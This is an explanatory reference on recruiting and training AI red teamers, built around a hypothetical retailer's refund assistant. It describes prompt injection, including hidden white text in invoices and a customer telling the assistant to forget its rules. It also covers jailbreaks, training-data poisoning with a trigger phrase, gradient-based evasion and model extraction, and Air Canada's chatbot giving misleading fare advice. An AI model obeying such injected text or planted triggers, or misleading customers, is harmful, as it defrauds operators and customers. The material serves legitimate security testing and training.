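# Recruiting and training AI red teamers from machine learning, data and site reliability work

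## What AI red teamers do

In AI red teaming, testers attack an AI system with its owner's permission to find security flaws and harmful behaviour before customers or criminals do. NIST, the American standards agency, defines it more loosely in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it from a Prussian table-top game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy, through Cold War simulations to the US National Security Agency, whose red teams began probing classified systems in the 1980s. Red teaming then became part of offensive security, the profession of breaking into computer systems with permission to find their weaknesses. AI systems are unlike the targets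 that profession was used to. The people who build AI systems, supply their data or keep them running know them best, but most have never broken into a computer system. An organisation short of AI red teamers might recruit from this group, provided it understands what the work involves.

### A support assistant that can pay out money

For example, a customer might tell the support assistant on a retailer's website that a kettle arrived broken, and upload the invoice. The assistant reads the invoice, checks the returns policy and refunds the customer. It is built around a language model, a program that writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far and adding it to that text. The model's training data did not include this invoice, so other software fetches the invoice and the relevant page of the policy, a step called retrieval, and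 adds both to the model's input alongside the retailer's instructions and the customer's message. The retailer has also connected the model to its payment system, which makes the assistant an agent, meaning a model that can act through tools.

All of this reaches the model as one run of text. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In the direct form, the customer types that the assistant should forget its rules and refund four hundred pounds. In the indirect form, the text arrives in a document, so the attacker never has to use the assistant. For example, a dishonest seller on the retailer's marketplace could print a line in white text on a white background at the foot of its invoices, saying that the complaint is settled and no refund is due. If an honest customer then uploads the invoice, the assistant could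 turn down the claim.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack familiar to security people, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat whatever is in the form as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never have such a fix, because a model has no internal division between data and instructions to enforce. David C adds that many colleagues with web security experience assume the two attacks are alike. A career in security therefore does not by itself teach someone how a model fails.

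A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a customer might put a request for dangerous chemistry inside a bedtime story. Some jailbreaks take little technical skill. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of work at Microsoft, describes a model that usually refused typed illegal requests but often complied when testers placed the same words over an image.

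The assistant depends on an ML pipeline, the chain of systems that collects data and then trains, stores and serves a model. The retailer's pipeline might save each week's chats, filter them, use them to adjust the model, store the new version and copy it to the servers that answer customers. Anyone who can add false chats to the collected data may change the answers customers get.

Attackers can also get in through the ordinary software around a model. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a test of a bank's chatbot before launch by Mandiant, a security firm within Google Cloud that sells such tests. The testers found an exposed interface and an old-fashioned SQL injection flaw. They could also alter the chat history on its way back to the server. The model accepted the forged history as genuine, and the testers could make unauthorised changes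 to accounts. A tester would probably have needed to know both models and databases to find all of these flaws.

### Neighbouring kinds of test

The retailer will also test its assistant in other ways. Ordinary quality testing uses a list of expected results to check that the assistant does what its designers intended, such as giving a refund for a valid invoice but not for an expired one. A benchmark uses a fixed set of questions and a fixed method of scoring, which makes it easy to compare models. But as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, it can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes far more human effort, but it can find harms that nobody had listed.

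In a penetration test, assessors "attempt to circumvent or defeat the security features of a system", according to one of the definitions in NIST's *penetration testing*. At the retailer, they might try to reach the customer database. Red teaming in the older, security sense is a larger exercise. CACM's *Unlocking Offensive Security to Stay Ahead of Cyber Threats* describes it as a simulated attack by an organised group, which also tests whether the defenders notice and respond. AI red teamers take the attacker's approach from both, but their findings include failures that defeat no security feature, such as an assistant mocking a grieving customer.

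These boundaries are not settled. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, treats the practice in *AI Red Teaming* as third-party evaluation and as one part of ordinary software testing. Taken literally, "third-party" would exclude in-house teams such as Microsoft's. Automated attacks in large numbers also start to resemble a benchmark, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses the resulting confusion over what counts as red teaming.

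The most important dispute for anyone hiring is whether AI red teaming is part of security. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that it is, drawing on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. None of the conventional teams in those papers had attacked an AI component, and none of the AI teams reported scanning a system or analysing it for ordinary vulnerabilities. Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that security practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it goes through the model. The example of the bank's chatbot supports their argument. The argument is weaker for a model with no tools or private data attached, because there is little besides the model to attack.

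### The same attack can fail and then work

In traditional security testing, the same tool used on the same input generally gives the same result. With generative AI, a prompt may fail on the first attempt and succeed on a later one, as Microsoft explains in its guidance for security professionals. In CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne says one attack might work once in a hundred tries, another ten times and another ninety.

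If a tester talks the retailer's assistant into a false refund on the first attempt, that may be a serious hole or a fluke. If a colleague then tries the same words twenty times and gets nowhere, that does not prove the assistant is safe. The retailer needs to know how often the attack works and under what conditions. As in an experiment, somebody has to decide what counts as success, hold everything else steady and repeat the attempt enough times. To test whether an image generator stereotyped men and women, Microsoft's testers wrote prompts that mentioned "a secretary" or "a boss" without giving a gender, ran each one 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

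AI red teamers also have to repeat tests, because a result from March may not hold in April. Developers keep rewriting the standing instructions they give a model, and in Microsoft's experience AI systems change faster than other software.

### Harm with no attacker present

An AI system can do damage even without the opponent that offensive security assumes. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt went to the airline's website in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a traveller who had already flown could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the answer, paid $1,630.36 for two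 flights and applied for the reduction within the week. Air Canada refused, though an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The airline argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it ran, so it may not have been a language model, although writers on AI often cite the case as a failure of AI. Whatever kind it was, nobody attacked it, and a tester could have found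 the fault by asking an ordinary customer's question.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a system produces it for an innocent user than when it produces the same content for a determined attacker, yet most research assumes an attacker. Incident records also support looking beyond attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running in the August 2026 risk ranking by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes such lists for software developers. By recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten, whereas misinformation, meaning wrong answers that people believe, would have ranked near the top. OWASP says that companies fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks become public. Injections may also be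 undercounted because successful ones often go unnoticed, while customers complain about wrong answers. The counts don't show which explanation is right, but they do suggest that a team staffed only to imitate criminals would overlook a good share of what goes wrong.

Agents make both kinds of failure more harmful. "Excessive agency", which means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third on the same list. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) describes a shift from models that generate content to agents that act. If the retailer's assistant misreads the returns policy, it can issue a wrong refund before anyone checks.

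### The working day

Microsoft's team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to how it could happen. At the retailer, testers would first list harmful outcomes, such as money going to the wrong person, one customer's invoice reaching another or false advice about returns. They would then work out how each could happen, given what the assistant can do, and try to make it happen. Testers write up whatever works so that others can repeat it. Microsoft's testers stop there because the product teams fix the problems.

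The job title "AI red teamer" covers very different work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or closely related work, more than half of them with less than a year's experience. One described a day of reading about new threats, planning tests with colleagues, setting up an environment, simulating attacks, and then writing a report with suggested fixes for other departments. Another worked at a social media company in a team of four, each responsible for monitoring an assigned list of keywords. A third, at an outsourcing firm, described simulating hackers and looking for security bugs. Three of the 17 were engineers who did red teaming on top of another job. The work varied this much even though the study excluded people whose testing did not concern harm to users, so its sample leans towards harmful content and away from infrastructure.

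### Four occupations

Machine learning engineers build models and keep them working. The 18 interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) were responsible for developing, retraining, monitoring and deploying models that users depended on. At the retailer, such an engineer might start the morning with a chart showing that the assistant has begun to misread one supplier's invoices. She reads a few dozen bad conversations, adds corrected examples to the training data and starts a training run. Later she compares the new version with the old on examples that were not used to train either, and releases it to a small share of customers first. She spends much of her remaining time on the code that sends documents to the model and returns its answers. The title of a later version of the interview study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), gives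 a fair idea of what these engineers worry about.

Data scientists use data to answer questions. If the retailer's managers want to know whether the assistant has reduced complaints, a data scientist decides what counts as a complaint, pulls the records, removes the duplicates and compares customers who used the assistant with similar ones who did not. The harder part is working out how much of the difference could be chance and explaining that to people who wanted a yes or a no. Data engineers write and repair the nightly jobs that copy orders, chats and invoices from the shop's systems into a data store where colleagues can use them. When a supplier renames a column and half the invoices go missing, a data engineer finds the fault, fixes it and adds a check that will raise an alert if it happens again. Data engineers also often control who may read which records.

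Site reliability engineers keep large online services running, and try to do so with software rather than manual work. They set a target, such as answering 99.9 per cent of requests, and track how close the service comes to missing it. They also take turns on call. If refunds stall at three in the morning, the engineer on call gets the alert, traces the fault through a dozen connected services and undoes the change that caused it. The team then writes an account of the failure, in which by custom they look for causes without assigning blame. Between incidents they automate chores, plan for busy seasons and rehearse breakdowns, sometimes by switching off a working server to see what else fails.

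People who work in machine learning, data and site reliability all spend part of the week finding out why something failed, but none of them breaks into systems for a living. Which parts of AI red teaming could each of them do now, and which would they need training for?

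## Levels of the work and the knowledge each requires

A machine learning engineer with no security experience could start some AI red teaming tasks immediately, but could do real damage attempting others. Because the job title doesn't distinguish between these tasks, this reference sorts the work into five levels by the knowledge required: behaviour testing, application testing, measured and automated testing, pipeline and infrastructure testing, and full-scope operations. These levels were devised for this reference and are not an industry standard.

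The levels classify tasks rather than people. Later levels mostly require more knowledge of engineering and security, but nobody has to work through them in order. A good statistician might do measured testing for years without ever testing a web application. The levels also don't rank findings by importance, since five minutes of chatting can reveal the worst fault in the system.

### What counts as a prerequisite

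A prerequisite is knowledge a person must have before she can do a task or follow a course. One way to test whether something is a prerequisite for a task is to imagine a capable person who lacks that knowledge but has everything else the job normally provides, such as time, tools and written instructions. The knowledge is a prerequisite if she would fail or could not tell whether she had succeeded. If she would only be slower or find less, the knowledge is helpful but not required. For example, a tester doesn't need to know the retailer's returns policy beforehand, because she can look it up, but she does need to know how to apply it to an awkward case.

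Tools can change what a tester needs to know. A coding assistant can write a script that sends the same prompt five hundred times, so a tester no longer has to be able to write one from scratch. She still has to read the script well enough to notice if it counts every error message as a refusal.

Course pages and job advertisements use "requirements" much more loosely. They list knowledge the task needs alongside knowledge, or even equipment, that a course assumes. For example, SANS's *SEC536*, a three-day course in attacking AI systems, rules out laptops with Apple's own processors because they cannot run the virtual machines for its exercises, although attacking a chatbot does not require an Intel processor. Similarly, a course may require some knowledge only because its teachers expected students to have it already and so left it out of the course.

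Other requirements exist to reduce the number of applicants. If three hundred people apply for one post at the retailer, asking for a degree and five years of penetration testing might cut that to twenty. Those who remain may well be better on average, but some of those rejected could have done the job. Employers can also change such a filter without changing the work. The US Defense Department (DoD) used to accept a degree as a qualification for many of its cyber posts only with particular accreditations. It dropped that condition in September 2025 (DoD, 2025), and the work presumably stayed the same. A filter based on years in security is especially damaging for an organisation that wants entrants, because it removes everyone the organisation is trying to reach.

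### The five levels at the retailer

In behaviour testing, a tester talks to the assistant as an ordinary or badly behaved customer would and judges its answers. She might ask in a dozen different ways whether she can return an opened mattress and compare each answer with the policy. She might also hide a forbidden request in a bedtime story. She must read the language of the conversation well, recognise a wrong or harmful answer, and record exactly what she typed so that a colleague can repeat it. Recognising a harmful answer can take more knowledge than people expect. A returns clerk can judge the assistant's answers about mattresses, but judging its answers about mixing two cleaning products takes some chemistry. Knowing how models are trained, or which jailbreaks have worked elsewhere, helps a tester find faults faster. It isn't essential, since Jake Moffatt came across Air Canada's faulty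 advice without looking for faults.

Application testing treats the assistant as software that happens to contain a model. The tester prepares an invoice with a hidden line of white text, uploads it from a test account and checks whether the assistant turns down a valid claim. She then intercepts her browser's request, changes the customer number and checks whether the assistant fetches somebody else's invoice. She needs to understand HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to exchange requests and replies, and APIs, the interfaces programs use to call one another. She also needs to know the difference between authentication, which establishes who a user is, and authorisation, which determines what that user may do.

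The tester must also be able to trace what the model can actually do. A chat can include confirmation of a refund that the model never made, so a tester who reads only the chat may report a theft when the payment system never received an instruction.

Machine learning theory is helpful at this level but not required. The tester needs to know that the model receives instructions and documents as one run of text, which takes ten minutes to explain, but she doesn't need to know how to train a model. She can also test the invoice without experience of older web attacks, but without that experience she would probably have missed the SQL injection flaw that Mandiant found in the bank's chatbot. Testing a whole application therefore requires that experience, though some tasks within the test do not.

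Measured and automated testing measures how often an attack works and whether a fix changes that rate. Suppose the retailer's developers rewrite the assistant's standing instructions to make it resist hidden text in invoices. A tester might write forty versions of the hidden line, run each one a hundred times with the old instructions and a hundred times with the new, and compare the attack success rates, the share of attempts that succeed. This produces eight thousand answers, too many to read, so she uses an automated judge, a model or program that classifies each attempt as a success or failure.

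She needs enough programming to run the test and check that it did what she intended. She also needs to understand how chance affects the results. If an attack works in 3 of 20 attempts, its measured success rate is 15 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent. An attack that works 10 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance of failing in all 20 attempts (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). She also has to compare the judge's decisions with her own on a sample of answers. If the judge counts "I have refunded you" as a success whether or not any money moved, its eight thousand decisions will measure claimed refunds instead of actual ones. Web security knowledge is useful, but a colleague who has it can supply the attack.

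Pipeline and infrastructure testing covers the systems that produce and run the model. At the retailer, testers might check whether a contractor who labels chats for the weekly retraining could change what the assistant tells customers. Working on a copy of the pipeline, they would add a batch of false chats, let the retraining run and compare the result with a model trained without them. They might also check whether an ordinary employee's account can overwrite the stored model. Testers need to know how data moves from collection through training to the live service, and how cloud systems grant permissions. They also need to know how to avoid breaking the service and how to undo their changes. The retraining test also requires knowing how to compare two models fairly, since two training runs on the same data can give different results. Skill at writing jailbreaks adds little. Being able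 to write specialised attack code helps, but it isn't needed to abuse an account that has too many permissions.

In a full-scope operation, the testers imitate an entire attack on the live organisation, usually without warning most of the defenders. The goal might be to move ten thousand pounds in refunds to an account the testers control, starting with only the public website. They might learn from the assistant which payment software the retailer uses, trick an employee into giving up a password, and use it to work towards the refund system. They need to know how to choose and combine attacks, move between systems and avoid detection. They must also stay within the law and the written terms of their permission, and recognise when a real customer is about to lose money so that they can stop.

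This is the level where the task itself requires experience in offensive security, at least for whoever leads. A newcomer can contribute knowledge of the model while others handle the break-in. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, written for makers of the most advanced AI models, gives a sense of the opponents such exercises imitate. It describes one class of attacker as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to a million euros. A retailer will mostly face weaker attackers.

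| Level | Task on the retailer's assistant | Prerequisites | Knowledge that only helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour testing | Check whether it gives false advice on returns or dangerous advice on products | Reading the language well; recognising a wrong or harmful answer; keeping a repeatable record | How models are trained; known jailbreaks; scripting |
| Application testing | Hide instructions in an invoice; try to fetch another customer's documents | HTTP and APIs; authentication and authorisation; tracing what reaches the model and what its tools do; for a whole application, common web attacks | Machine learning theory; Python |
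| Measured and automated testing | Find out whether new instructions make the invoice attack work less often | Enough programming to run and check a test; experimental design; chance and sample size; checking an automated judge | Web security; experience of inventing attacks |
| Pipeline and infrastructure testing | See whether false chats, or an ordinary staff account, can alter the model | How the ML pipeline works; cloud permissions; working safely and undoing changes; for retraining tests, comparing models | Writing attack code; jailbreaks |
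| Full-scope operations | Try to obtain refunds fraudulently, starting from the public website | Combining attacks across systems; avoiding detection; law and terms of permission; judging when to stop | Deep knowledge of models in every member, provided one has it |

### Why courses ask for different things

Training companies disagree about what a beginner in AI red teaming should already know. Informa Connect's *Offensive Security for GenAI Models and Agent Systems*, an online foundations course from the Black Hat series of security events, requires intermediate Python and familiarity with basic machine learning concepts. Students need no experience of AI security, though Informa Connect calls general security knowledge "beneficial". For its SEC536 course, SANS expects students to be comfortable with HTTP APIs and to know the general concepts of web and application security, but makes a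 background in AI and experience with Python optional.

AI-300, an advanced course that OffSec launched in March 2026, calls for "solid cybersecurity fundamentals" and basic familiarity with AI systems, including language models. The training company QA sells a two-day course that requires a solid foundation in security principles and basic scripting in Python or Bash, but no experience of machine learning or data science.

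These requirements depend on whom a course is meant to teach rather than on the attacks it covers. The Black Hat and QA courses both cover prompt injection, jailbreaks and attacks on agents, and both teach PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for automating such tests. They also share a supplier, Tinycode, which runs the Black Hat course with the organisers and provides the practice platform for QA's. But QA's course is for security professionals, so it assumes security knowledge and introduces machine learning as it goes. Black Hat's is also for machine learning engineers, and requiring a security background would exclude many of them.

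The exercises explain much of the remaining difference. Black Hat's students write their own Python scripts to simulate attacks, so they need to know Python before they start. SANS supplies a prepared virtual machine, and students use Python mainly to customise what is on it. OffSec's course ends with an exam that simulates an attack on an AI environment, which leaves little room for teaching the basics of either field. QA's requirement looks low for its syllabus, since students build an automated jailbreaking method from scratch. Someone who has only scripted a little in Bash would probably need a lot of help with that.

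Difficulty labels are a poor guide for entrants. A penetration tester who has never used Python would struggle with the Black Hat course for "beginners", but could probably start QA's "intermediate" course after writing a few Bash scripts. Lists of suitable students can also mislead. SANS lists data scientists and ML platform engineers among the intended students for SEC536, but it also says that the material suits security professionals with hands-on experience, and it recommends taking two general hacking courses first. A data scientist who read only the list might arrive without the knowledge of web security that the exercises assume.

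All four companies earn money by filling places, so they have a reason to describe their audiences broadly. They also have a reason not to set requirements too low, since students who can't follow the course complain. None of the four course descriptions gives completion rates by background, so a reader can't tell from them how much a missing requirement matters. An entrant can still usefully read each list of requirements as a statement of what the course will not teach.

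### A linguist and a coder

Suppose the retailer's assistant replies in whatever language a customer uses. A linguist on the team asks it about a recalled heater in both English and Somali. It warns in English that the heater can catch fire, but says in Somali that the heater is safe to use. The linguist has never written code, but is the only person on the team who reads Somali.

She is doing behaviour testing, and on this task she is the only person in the team who meets the prerequisites. Her colleagues have translation software, so whether a tester must read Somali depends on the fault. It may not be necessary for the heater, because even a rough translation would show that the warning had gone. A translation is less likely to show that a reply to a bereaved customer was insulting when the insult lies in the choice of a word.

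The harder problem is that nobody can check her work. To measure how often the warning disappears, a programmer can ask the assistant the question five hundred times, but only the linguist can reliably label the replies. The team would do well to pay a second Somali reader to label some of them independently. If the two often disagree, the team cannot trust the count, however good the programming. But the linguist's finding matters even if she doesn't know Python. A colleague can write the code, and the retailer should correct the heater advice straight away.

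The coder has the opposite problem. In a week he builds a tool that sends forty thousand hostile messages to the assistant overnight and marks nine hundred of the replies as successes. In nearly all of these, the assistant repeated a swear word as instructed. In three, it showed one customer another customer's invoice. The coder sorts the results by frequency, so he writes his report about the swearing and leaves out the invoices.

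His work appears to place him at the level of measured and automated testing, but he lacks one of its prerequisites. Designing a test includes deciding which outcome is worth counting, and he never did. He also lacks the ability to recognise harm, which even the most basic behaviour testing requires. People can reach one of the five levels without passing through those below it, so his work at this level doesn't show that he learned to recognise harm at a lower one.

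Testers at every level therefore need a sense of consequences, although the consequences differ. A behaviour tester has to see that false advice could start a fire, and a pipeline tester has to see that write access to the stored model matters more than a crashed dashboard. The coder can do useful work immediately if a colleague chooses the targets and reviews the findings, but he isn't ready to work alone.

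### What official frameworks require

Governments have begun to describe what people who work in AI security and testing should know. In the United States, NIST maintains the NICE Framework, a catalogue of cybersecurity work that employers use to write job descriptions and plan training. AI Security is one of the framework's competency areas, which CISA's *NICE Framework Competency Areas* describes as "clusters of related Knowledge and Skill statements". Employers can use a competency area with a defined job or on its own.

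NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025), released in December, describes the area as understanding AI systems and using them securely, to get their benefits while limiting the risks. This replaced a description that better fitted the area's name, which suggests a specification for people who attack or defend AI. In version 2.0.0, which CISA reproduces, the area covered securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it where it is in use and countering AI with malicious users. The new release also added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. NIST called the contents a "broad, basic set" when explaining its plans for the area, and said that descriptions of particular jobs might still need updating.

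The December 2025 text remains current in version 2.2.0 (April 2026), the latest listed in NIST's *NICE Framework Change Logs*. The summary of that release, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), mentions an updated AI Security description, but this seems to be left over from the previous summary, since the changes listed beneath it concern cryptography and secure software development. Employers can use AI Security as a checklist of general knowledge for anyone who handles AI, but it is too broad to show whether someone can test an application or measure an attack.

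DoD has come closer to describing the work itself. Its *Cyber Workforce Framework* divides the workforce into seven groups and 74 work roles. *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*, also from DoD, lists 67 core items of knowledge, skill, ability and task for one of those roles. The specialist should know machine learning theory, computer networking, cyber threats and a programming language suitable for AI. The tasks include statistical hypothesis testing, studying how people use an AI system, and testing AI tools "against adversarial attacks in operationally realistic environments". The specialist should also be able to decide how rigorous a test needs to be and to draw conclusions from the results, which is where the coder went wrong.

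These items cover much of behaviour testing and measured testing, and some application testing. Reviewing an AI system's security architecture appears only among eight additional items. Breaking into a network is not listed, and DoD assigns that work to a separate role, Red Team Specialist. Defense Department slides from AFCEA (2026), an association for military communications and technology, place the AI tester among the data and AI jobs, alongside data scientists. The Red Team Specialist belongs to another group and was added recently, in version 5.1 of the framework. The slides list no change to the AI tester in that version. DoD's arrangement gives some support to the idea that data and machine learning people can do a good part of AI red teaming, though they must still learn about networks and threats.

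Few people will have all 67 items on their first day, and the list does not separate prerequisites from things a person could learn on the job. DoD has approved certificates and courses as basic qualifications for many of its cyber roles, but its December 2025 bulletin limits these to cybersecurity, information technology and supporting roles, which excludes the data and AI group. An employer can use DoD's description of an AI tester, but will have to devise its own way to check that someone fits it.

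The European Union has dealt with qualifications most directly, though only for a few companies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for AI developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to five to fifteen companies, and the retailer would not be one of them.

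Developers who sign the chapter promise that the teams evaluating their models will combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The chapter names red teaming as one of the evaluation methods. It lists several "indicative" qualifications for team members, any one of which can be enough. A PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience counts if it is relevant to the risk. Having designed an evaluation method that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used also counts, as do three years of work in a directly relevant field. If the field is new, equivalent experience can come from studying it or from working in a field with "directly transferable knowledge".

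That last provision matters to entrants because AI red teaming is a very new field, and an engineer who has spent three years measuring how models fail could make a good case that the knowledge transfers. The requirement to combine kinds of expertise also applies to the team, so a linguist and a programmer could meet it together. The chapter separately calls for red teaming of a developer's networks and physical access controls as one of its security measures, but it requires none of these qualifications for that work.

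The chapter sets a stricter standard for outside evaluators, who need significant expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in conducting model evaluations, and proper arrangements for protecting information. An entrant could therefore join a developer's own evaluation team with experience in a neighbouring field, while an outside firm would need people who had already conducted model evaluations.

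## What people from machine learning bring and lack

Machine learning engineers start with an advantage in one group of attacks, those that exploit how models learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) catalogues these attacks for NIST. Five of them draw directly on knowledge of how people train and run models: evasion, poisoning, model extraction, model inversion and membership inference.

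### Five attacks on models

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Suppose the retailer has a second, smaller model that flags likely forgeries among uploaded invoices. A fraudster could adjust a forged invoice until the model passes it. Engineers see accidental versions of this whenever a model that did well in testing fails on photos taken in poor light. They also know how to work out which changes to an input would affect the output most, because training relies on the same calculation. When a neural network is trained, a program calculates a gradient, which is a list of how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers, or weights, would alter its error. An attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates the gradient for the input instead.

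Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Someone who can slip false chats into the retailer's weekly retraining might add a few hundred in which any claim containing the words "as agreed with Martin" ends in a refund. The retrained assistant may then refund anyone who types the phrase. An engineer will see that the usual tests could miss this, because the phrase never occurs in the test examples and the average score barely moves. Cruder poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, usually shows up in the scores. Vassilev and colleagues list a few real cases, including Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted within a day in 2016, and spammers who sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. In each case the developers kept updating the model after release, as the retailer does. Checking the data itself for false entries is closer to a data engineer's job.

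In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs and uses the outputs to work out its weights or to build a copy that behaves much the same. Many engineers have legitimately done something similar by training a small model to imitate a large one. A fraudster who copied the forgery detector could practise on the copy without anyone noticing the failed attempts.

Model inversion uses a model to recover information about its training data. The attacker might start with a blank image and keep adjusting it until the model assigns it to some category with high confidence. If the retailer had trained its detector to recognise each seller's invoices, the result might look like a seller's letterhead. This recovers a typical member of the category rather than any particular training image. The engineer already knows the calculation from evasion attacks. Language models can leak training data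 more directly, by repeating it. An assistant retrained on customers' chats might output somebody's address.

In membership inference, an attacker tries to establish whether a particular record was in a model's training data. That alone can breach someone's privacy, for example if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. The simplest method relies on models' tendency to make smaller errors on examples they trained on than on new ones. The attacker measures the model's error on the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the error is below a threshold. Machine learning engineers know this gap in error well because they spend much of their time trying to reduce it. They would also know how easily the test can go wrong. If all the known training chats come from June and all the others from December, the test may only be detecting seasonal topics such as Christmas.

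NIST's list of attacks on predictive models, which sort or score things, covers all five. Its list for generative AI includes poisoning and membership inference but not evasion or model extraction. Prompt injection appears under every heading in that list except supply chain attacks. So some of what an engineer knows will be more useful on the retailer's forgery detector than on its assistant.

### A hundred tiny changes

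Suppose the forgery detector reduces each invoice to a ten-by-ten grid of squares and records the brightness of each square from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It is a linear classifier, so it multiplies each of the 100 values by a weight, adds up the results and a fixed constant, and flags the invoice if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.1 or -0.1, and a forged invoice scores +0.3.

The forger darkens every square with a positive weight and brightens every square with a negative weight, each by 0.05. (This assumes that no square is already too dark or too bright to change.) Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which is too little to matter alone. Together, the 100 changes lower it by 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, so the score drops from +0.3 to -0.2 and the detector passes the forgery.

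Random smudges of the same size would almost certainly fail. About half would raise the score and half would lower it, so they would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.05. The forger succeeds by choosing the direction of each change. More inputs make this easier. With 10,000 squares and weights of the same size, changes of 0.0005 would be enough.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. They tested it on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent, although people can still read digits altered this much. They believed that deep neural networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly.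 *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it measured were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, which contradicts this assumption. The attack still works on deep networks, but the sum above doesn't fully explain why.

The forger needs to know the sign of each weight. If the detector displays its score, he can change one square at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After 101 uploads, including one of the unaltered invoice, he knows every weight and has therefore also extracted the model. If the detector shows only "pass" or "flag", he needs a cleverer method, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries, even against deep networks. An engineer could suggest hiding the score and limiting uploads, which would slow the forger down but not stop him.

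Large language models differ because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed by 0.05. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a tester with full access can calculate a gradient for those numbers, but a slightly altered list usually does not correspond to any token. Attacks on text therefore use the gradient to pick promising substitutions and then try them out. The result is often a string of gibberish that the attacker adds to a request. If the assistant also accepts photographs, the attacker can adjust pixels instead. Language models also follow instructions, a weakness the linear classifier lacks, so an attacker can often get what he wants by asking in plain English.

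### Do attackers need to know any of this?

Microsoft's experience suggests that understanding the inside of a model helps an attacker less than one might expect. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as attacks that use gradients, and sometimes better. Gradient attacks need a lot of computing and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. In one operation, Microsoft's testers wrote all their prompt injections by hand. They used prompts in a language that is rare in training data to discover a system's internal functions, then used an indirect prompt injection to generate a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data.

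Criminals seem to work similarly. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team, describes searching Reddit, Discord and other places where people trade jailbreaks. Handwritten ones were everywhere, but the computed strings of gibberish didn't appear. But people only post what they are willing to share, and a gang with a reliable computed attack would have good reason to keep it private.

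The best-known evidence comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). The researchers examined 4,600 web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain, and identified 100 that seemed designed to fool it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images. But the sample excludes pages that the detector confidently passed, which would include the most successful attacks. Later work often relies on the same researchers. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

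Even where gradients help, an attacker may be able to do without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a gradient attack on a malware detector already in use. The gradient mainly shortens the search for changes that evade detection, and the paper acknowledges that a real attacker might instead try random changes and keep whichever worked best.

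Knowledge of model internals is more clearly useful for checking defences. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to test with full knowledge of a system is to see how it would withstand the worst possible attacker. For years, researchers have published defences that fail against attacks designed specifically to beat them, and one team defeated 13 in a single study. If the retailer's developers say a new filter catches hidden text in invoices, a machine learning engineer is a good person to try to get past it.

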